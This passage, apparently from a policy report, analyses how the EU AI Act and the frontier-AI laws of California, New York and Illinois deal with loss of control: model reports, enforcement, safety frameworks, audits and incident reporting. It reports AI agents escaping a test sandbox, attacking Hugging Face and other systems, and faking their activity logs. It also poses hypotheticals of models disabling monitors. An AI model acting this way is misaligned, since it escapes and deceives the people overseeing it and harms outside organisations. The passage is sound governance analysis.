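The company sets all this out in a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why the risk is acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable. It also describes the tests and safeguards, and includes the outside evaluators' reports and at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are chosen at random, which makes it harder to show officials only flattering examples.

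The AI Office should have the report by the time Tern goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The EU does not require advance approval for models like Tern, so it can go on sale on 1 June even if no official has read the report. A company generally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

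### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could do little about a breach. It could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. That changed on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, lists what the AI Office can now do:

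- demand information and documents;
- get access to a model to evaluate it;
- require corrective measures or measures that reduce a risk;
- in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled;
- fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, 3% would be €1.5 million, so the €15 million limit applies instead, which is 30% of its annual turnover.

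The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This penalty matters for loss of control because most of the evidence is held by the companies. Without it, a developer with bad test results would be better off withholding them.

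WSGR Data Advisor notes that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. Providers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. But the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and the AI Office's powers over those models began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

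### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained these powers just after the incidents that would test them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July.

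The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they went to various providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found supervision "very cooperative" until then.

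The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier added that the Act was now "fully enforced". The Commission did have its full enforcement powers by then, but it had not yet fully used them.

In October, it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office's requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question, which concerns loss of control, was whether models run in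 environments they cannot break out of. Companies that refuse to answer can be fined.

By late November, the Commission had also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment and safeguards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

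Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act applies to them at all.

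People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it covers risks that come from a model's development. Signatories to the Code also recognise that they should assess risks both before and after release. But the Code cannot extend the Act, and an explicit exemption is hard to override through interpretation.

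The Commission's case would be stronger if a company later sold the same model in Europe, because the Commission could then argue that the tests were part of the assessment the company owed for that product. The Commission cannot settle the question by publishing its own interpretation, because its guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

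### Companies that set their own limits

In Tern's case, the company wrote the tiers, ran most of the tests and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The most common criticism of the European approach is that it lets companies judge their own risk in this way. CSET describes a process that providers repeat until their models reach an acceptable level of risk, and the providers determine that level. A company in a close race has a strong incentive to place tier 3 just beyond the model it plans to release next.

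Regulators of older technologies often set the risk limit themselves. In aviation, the usual standard is that an airliner's systems should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can design to that figure because they have decades of data on how parts fail. Nobody has such data on loss of control, so an official figure would be largely a guess, and it might stay in force long after better evidence appeared. Companies also know their models better than officials do. These are good reasons to let companies propose the limits, but not to let them make the final decision.

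The Code does limit how companies set their tiers. A company must justify its tiers before it knows the results, and it must record any later change in a dated entry that explains what changed and why. If the company moved the boundary of tier 3 a week after Tern crossed it, the AI Office would see both versions. The requirement to be "state-of-the-art" also lets officials compare companies, so one with much looser tiers than its competitors would have trouble defending them, but this comparison wouldn't help if all the companies loosened their tiers together.

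The AI Office can reject a company's limits, as defenders of the system say, but only indirectly, because there is no procedure for approving or refusing a framework. If officials believed that a tier 2 model like Tern should not have open internet access, they could try to fine the company for breaching Article 55, but they would have to show that its assessment or safeguards were inadequate. To demand stronger safeguards, they would first have to evaluate Tern and find a serious and substantiated concern. If the company then refused, the Commission could fine it, but the company could challenge the fine in court, and Tern might be on sale throughout the process.

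The AI Office also needs enough people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and that the Commission had launched a tool for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be particularly useful because an employee may know that a company ignored a failed test or chose its tiers to fit a release date.

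Even a larger staff would depend heavily on what companies report. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results, and to use all its powers, including fines.

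On balance, the criticism is right about how the system works today, and the reply describes what it could become. A company that skips the assessment or conceals its results runs a real legal risk, but the risk is much smaller for one that carries out every step and sets a generous limit, because no official has yet publicly rejected a company's tiers. The Commission came closest to reviewing such limits in November, when it asked about how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments.

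## The duty to publish a safety plan and keep to it: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois give developers even more freedom than the EU does to decide how to deal with the risk of losing control of a model. Their laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty if it does not. The laws do not set a safety standard that a model has to meet.

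California acted first, with SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 is meant to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach".

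### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025), as collected in AGORA, mentions loss of control in its opening findings, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. The findings impose no duties, but the main duty, set out later, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. The subject most relevant to loss of control is the risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough.

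Tern, the hypothetical model in the previous section, would fall outside SB 53 because its training used half the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Suppose the same company trains a successor with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earns $2 billion a year. The company's framework requires engineers to test whether the model can disable its monitor before letting it work on the company's own code. If the model succeeds more than once in 100 attempts, a person must approve every change it makes.

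The model succeeds four times, but a manager still lets it work without approvals. The company has failed to comply with its framework, and California can seek a penalty even if the model does no harm. If the company had set the limit at ten successes, the same decision would have been lawful.

The company could also loosen the rule first. It must review its framework at least once a year and may change the framework at any time. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That seems to allow a company to relax a rule, rely on the change immediately and explain it weeks later.

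When the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report. This can be part of the system card, the technical document that developers usually issue with a new model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can meet that last requirement by saying so.

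The models that pose the greatest risk of loss of control may never be released to customers, so the rules on internal use matter more. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law therefore covers research that the EU's AI Act may exempt. But the state receives only summaries, and the public does not see them because they are exempt from California's public records law.

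Before publishing, developers may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a breach.

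### Whistleblowers and penalties

Because the companies hold so much of the information, the state may depend on employees to learn of a breach. SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to keep them silent.

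A safety engineer who loses her job after reporting the missing approvals can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their officers and directors every quarter. A programmer outside the safety team who noticed the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

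Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to the Assembly committee. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company of about that size is €600 million.

The total could be higher if a court found many violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard might count as one violation, or as one for every day the model stayed on the market.

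SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish the basic report and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. The state would have to use another law, such as its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

### What New York and Illinois add

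New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows the Californian model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Published accounts of the New York law's penalties differ because the bill was amended. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to the summary on the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50.

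New York's main addition is a specialised office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay fees that cover its costs. The office can also issue rules and publishes an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) explains that the office oversees compliance, while the Attorney General brings lawsuits. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to make general rules about frameworks.

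It is less clear whether New York requires a better plan. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But the State Senate's announcement lists a duty to describe safety plans "in detail" among the protections that go beyond California's. If the new office takes that phrase seriously, it could reject a plan too general to follow.

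Illinois went further, with broad support from both parties. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the signing to 7 July, but JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Pritzker signed on a Monday, which was the 6th.

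Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. It also covers the auditor's access and how the results are reported, kept and published, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois also has stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reports and stops its cities from making their own AI rules.

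| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

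OpenAI has endorsed this group of laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The company calls the idea "reverse federalism", in which states would create a common standard by copying one another while Congress has not set one. Three similar laws are cheaper to comply with than three unrelated ones. OpenAI's support also suggests that it finds the duties manageable, which critics could take as evidence that the duties are too light.

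### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI was the first developer to face a prominent accusation of breaking SB 53, less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This meant the model might help someone cause significant damage through cyberattacks, especially if they automated it or used it on a large scale.

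OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The dispute was therefore about a promise to guard against loss of control, even though a cybersecurity rating triggered it.

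The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it did not need them. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

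The two readings of the framework lead to different results only for a model with high cybersecurity risk and no long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. Under Midas's reading, OpenAI should have applied the safeguards regardless of what the autonomy tests showed, while under OpenAI's reading, whether it had to apply them depended on those tests.

But those tests are weak evidence. OpenAI conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes while it develops better methods. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

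The critics have the better argument on timing. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it before the release, and SB 53 would have required it only to publish the change and a reason. But the unclear sentence in the framework does not prove that OpenAI broke a promise, and OpenAI publicly explained its reading of that sentence on release. It also told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

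The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since, so it is still unclear who was right.

### Whether a vague plan escapes the law

If the case had gone to court, a judge would have had to interpret a document that the defendant wrote. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour California, but they also hesitate to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. Either approach seems possible because a framework resembles both a contract and a rule.

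SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days if its clarification was a material change, but required nothing more if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant. A company therefore has good reason to describe any late change as a clarification.

An ambiguous promise still has a limited number of possible meanings, and a court can choose among them. A promise that leaves everything to the company's judgement is a greater problem. Compare two invented ones:

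- "We will not release a model that disables its monitor in more than 1 of 100 tests until we have added a second monitor."
- "We will apply safeguards that we consider appropriate to each model's capabilities."

An employee with the test results could show that the company had broken the first commitment. The second is almost impossible to break, because the company could say it considered no further safeguards appropriate. SB 53 therefore exposes a careful company to more legal risk than an evasive one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires only that a company choose its own voluntary plan and be honest about it.

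California's law limits vagueness in two ways. A plan has to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, so the Attorney General could argue that a plan made up entirely of vague sentences like the second is not a "compliant document", and failing to publish a compliant document carries its own penalty. A company that privately had no intention of applying safeguards would also violate the ban on misleading statements. But neither limit sets a minimum amount of detail. A framework that covers all ten subjects in general terms would probably satisfy the law, at least until a court or the legislature decides otherwise.

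### The lawsuit California brought instead

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since taken OpenAI to court over other events. By the end of September 2026, his office was formally investigating the attack on Hugging Face and had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta also said the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

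On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company assured the public it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

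OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

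SB 53 was written to punish conduct such as misleading the public about safety and departing from a company's own policies. Yet the front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The available remedies may explain the choice, since SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a fine, but California also wants a court order to make OpenAI stop the risky testing. SB 53 was also a poor fit for the attack, which the state said fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

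SB 53 is still useful alongside the older laws because the state can use a company's published framework as evidence of what the company told the public, whichever law the state sues under. But a company that follows a weak framework may still face a lawsuit if its models harm others.

### The case for trusting companies and checking them

The experts whom Newsom convened called their approach "trust but verify". They start from the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Companies have most of the technical knowledge about frontier models, so lawmakers trust them to design their own precautions. In return, the companies disclose evidence about the risks, and public bodies check it. Lawmakers can write stricter rules once they know more.

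In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to carry out California's law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that the state's first decisions will shape how it manages these risks for years. They single out decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They think even governments that prefer different laws could learn from the results.

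The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute offers some support for this approach. A small watchdog group could compare OpenAI's plan with its safety report because both were public. OpenAI had a plan before California required one, so the group might have noticed the discrepancy without SB 53, but the company would have faced embarrassment at most. With SB 53 in force, OpenAI had to defend its reading of the plan as a matter of law.

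Mandatory disclosure also makes it harder for a less careful developer to stay silent, and reduces the advantage of disclosing less than a competitor. California's legislature found that the major companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or did so inconsistently. Officials can also see which precautions several companies have adopted, and might later make those compulsory.

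The main objection is that publishing a plan does not make a model safer. *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*, by anintent, quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, complaining that AI companies "grade their own homework". A company that sets itself easy tests can pass them all and publish an accurate report. Readers may then mistake its openness for evidence that the risk is low.

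California also relies mostly on what companies tell it. SB 53 gives no state body the power to test a model or to enter a company and inspect its records. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write. The Attorney General can demand more in an investigation, but the November complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a formal demand may not produce the evidence quickly.

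Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. They think California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents, and that it must also prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, with each generation building the next. A framework reviewed once a year would be a poor safeguard if models improved greatly within a few weeks.

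Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, all institutions the study discusses. These moves show how few people have the expertise that independent checking requires, though they do not discredit the study's argument.

### Who is able to audit a frontier developer

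Illinois's audits are the most direct answer to the complaint that developers judge their own compliance. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audits check whether a developer complies with its own framework, and some industry groups still object to them, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*.

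That purpose limits what an audit can achieve. An auditor in Illinois will compare a developer's conduct with a plan the developer wrote, whereas a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with standards written by others. If the plan allows a model to disable its monitor in 10 of 100 tests, an auditor who confirms that the model did so 10 times will have no breach to report.

Audits should work better against neglect. Suppose a company's framework requires a safety review before each internal use of a new model, and staff skipped the review in 4 of 200 cases. An auditor who examines 20 cases at random will miss all four about 65% of the time:

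(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65

An auditor who can search the complete records will find them. The value of the Illinois law will therefore depend heavily on how much access auditors get in practice.

Judging whether a company properly tested a model's ability to evade shutdown is harder than checking its records, because the auditor has to know how such tests fail, including when a model recognises that it is being tested. Accounting firms know how to audit but rarely do this kind of work, and many of the AI safety researchers who do it have worked for the AI companies or hope to. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, warns that the auditing industry Illinois needs does not yet exist at scale.

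Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the developers they audit hire them. With only a handful of large frontier developers as customers, an audit firm could lose much of its income by delivering one harsh report. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditors itself or approving a list of them.

A competent auditor could report that a promise in a safety plan is too vague to check, which would give the Attorney General a reason to question the whole framework. The delay until 2028 gives firms about 18 months from the law's signing to hire and train people who can do this. Until then, none of the three laws requires developers to hire an independent auditor.

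## Reporting incidents, and the test of July 2026

Until Illinois's audits begin, the states depend mainly on developers to tell them when something goes wrong. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to report serious incidents, but losing control of a model does not always count as one. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first large public test of these laws.

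### What counts as an incident in the three states

Under California's SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
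4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* by Arnold and Llerena (2026) of LawAI, a legal research institute.

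Loss of control is therefore not reportable by itself. Under the third category, a developer must report a model's escape only if it hurts someone, whether the escape lasts an hour or a month. The first category has the same limit, so a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of a model's weights until someone was injured.

Only the fourth category covers events that have done no harm. Suppose a model that works on its developer's code falsifies a log to hide from engineers that it is copying files. This is deception to subvert monitoring. If researchers had set up the situation to test whether the model would falsify logs, the exclusion for evaluations would apply, so developers do not have to report every successful safety test. Otherwise the developer has to judge whether the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not define "deceptive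 techniques" or "loss of control", and it gives no baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

### What counts in the EU

The AI Act's duty covers "serious incidents". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
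- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list does not mention loss of control or deception. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the list for AI systems, meaning complete products with a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

The European Commission has tried to fill the gap by also treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines. Its examples are cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights, including by the model itself. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also commit to reporting such breaches. Neither document is binding, so a company that has not signed could still argue that only the four results in the Act count.

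### Deadlines and recipients

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code |

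The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's. California has a shorter deadline for emergencies, giving developers 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Code's deadline depends on the harm: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

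New York's 72-hour reporting period can start in either of two ways, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its internal investigation. In California, a company that spent six weeks debating whether a model's behaviour had materially increased the risk could argue that it had not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident.

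A Californian report has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster. In California, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

The public may learn little even when a company reports. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The emergency office can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Members of the public can submit reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the office does not have to review those.

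### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. About 700 agents took part in the attack. The attack injured nobody, and the known financial damage was small.

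If the incident was reportable and the reporting period began by 21 July, when OpenAI made its announcement, California's deadline was 5 August at the latest. The Code's five days would have ended on 26 July. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 24 July if its law had been in force.

### Whether California required a report

New York's and Illinois's laws were still months from taking effect, so California's was the only state law that could have applied.

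SB 53 requires reports only for incidents that involve a frontier model. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the incident was above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the model was below the threshold, SB 53 encourages a report but does not require one.

Assuming the threshold was met, the incident clearly did not fit any of the first three categories. The agents had plainly escaped OpenAI's control, but the categories for loss of control and stolen weights both require death or bodily injury, and no one was killed or injured. The other category requires catastrophic harm, and the damage was far below that level.

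The deception category has several conditions, and the incident has to meet all of them.

**Deception against the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew at the time whether they had tried to hide what they did. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that, according to Pho's article in Mission Local, found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deceptive on almost any definition, and logs are a means of monitoring, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.

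**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking ability in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. It would be hard to argue that OpenAI designed the evaluation to make agents falsify their logs, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

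**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make some disaster more likely, and that a break-in with limited damage is far less serious than mass casualties. But the condition concerns risk, and hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without instructions, which is evidence of what such models might do to a hospital or a power grid. Whether this counts as an increase may depend on the baseline, because OpenAI already knew that the models were good at hacking but did not expect them to use that skill outside the test.

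Observers disagree about whether SB 53 required the attack to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also concludes that the law required no report. Arnold and Llerena find the answer "far from clear", and the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, also calls it unclear.

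KQED's reasoning oversimplifies the law. It says the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception category. It also says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. Snow's conclusion may still be correct because of the last condition, but it is an agency's view, given before METR and Redwood published their findings. A court would have to settle the question, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws instead.

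The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. SB 53 does not require a developer to answer any of these questions. The outside investigators could not answer all of them. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

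### Whether a cyberattack counts in the EU

Article 55 was in force in July 2026, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but it is less certain that the company had to.

Only one of the four results in the Act's definition, serious harm to property, could plausibly fit what happened. LawAI thinks "property" here probably means physical objects, and the agents damaged none. On that reading, the Act's wording alone did not require OpenAI to report.

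Under the Commission's broader reading, the question is whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The Commission's examples include a model that copies out its own weights, so the phrase covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. As evidence that the breach was serious, LawAI cites the escape from isolation, the roughly 1,200 agents involved, and the falsified records. As a signatory to the Code, OpenAI had also committed to report breaches that its models led to, directly or indirectly.

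The remaining difficulty is that the Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and the unreleased model was not intended for release. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Since an indirect role in an incident is enough for the reporting duty to apply, LawAI considers Sol the more natural basis for a report, which would also have to describe the unreleased model. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if only the unreleased model had been involved.

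The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because the AI Office can hardly supervise a risk it does not know about. The Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on this reading. But the argument for it is strongest against companies that signed the Code. Meta, which refused to sign and has since disclosed incidents of its own, could insist on the literal definition until a court rejects it.

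OpenAI's conduct shows how much of the decision to report is left to companies. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests this may be partly because it is unclear what the duty to report covers.

### Proposals to change California's law

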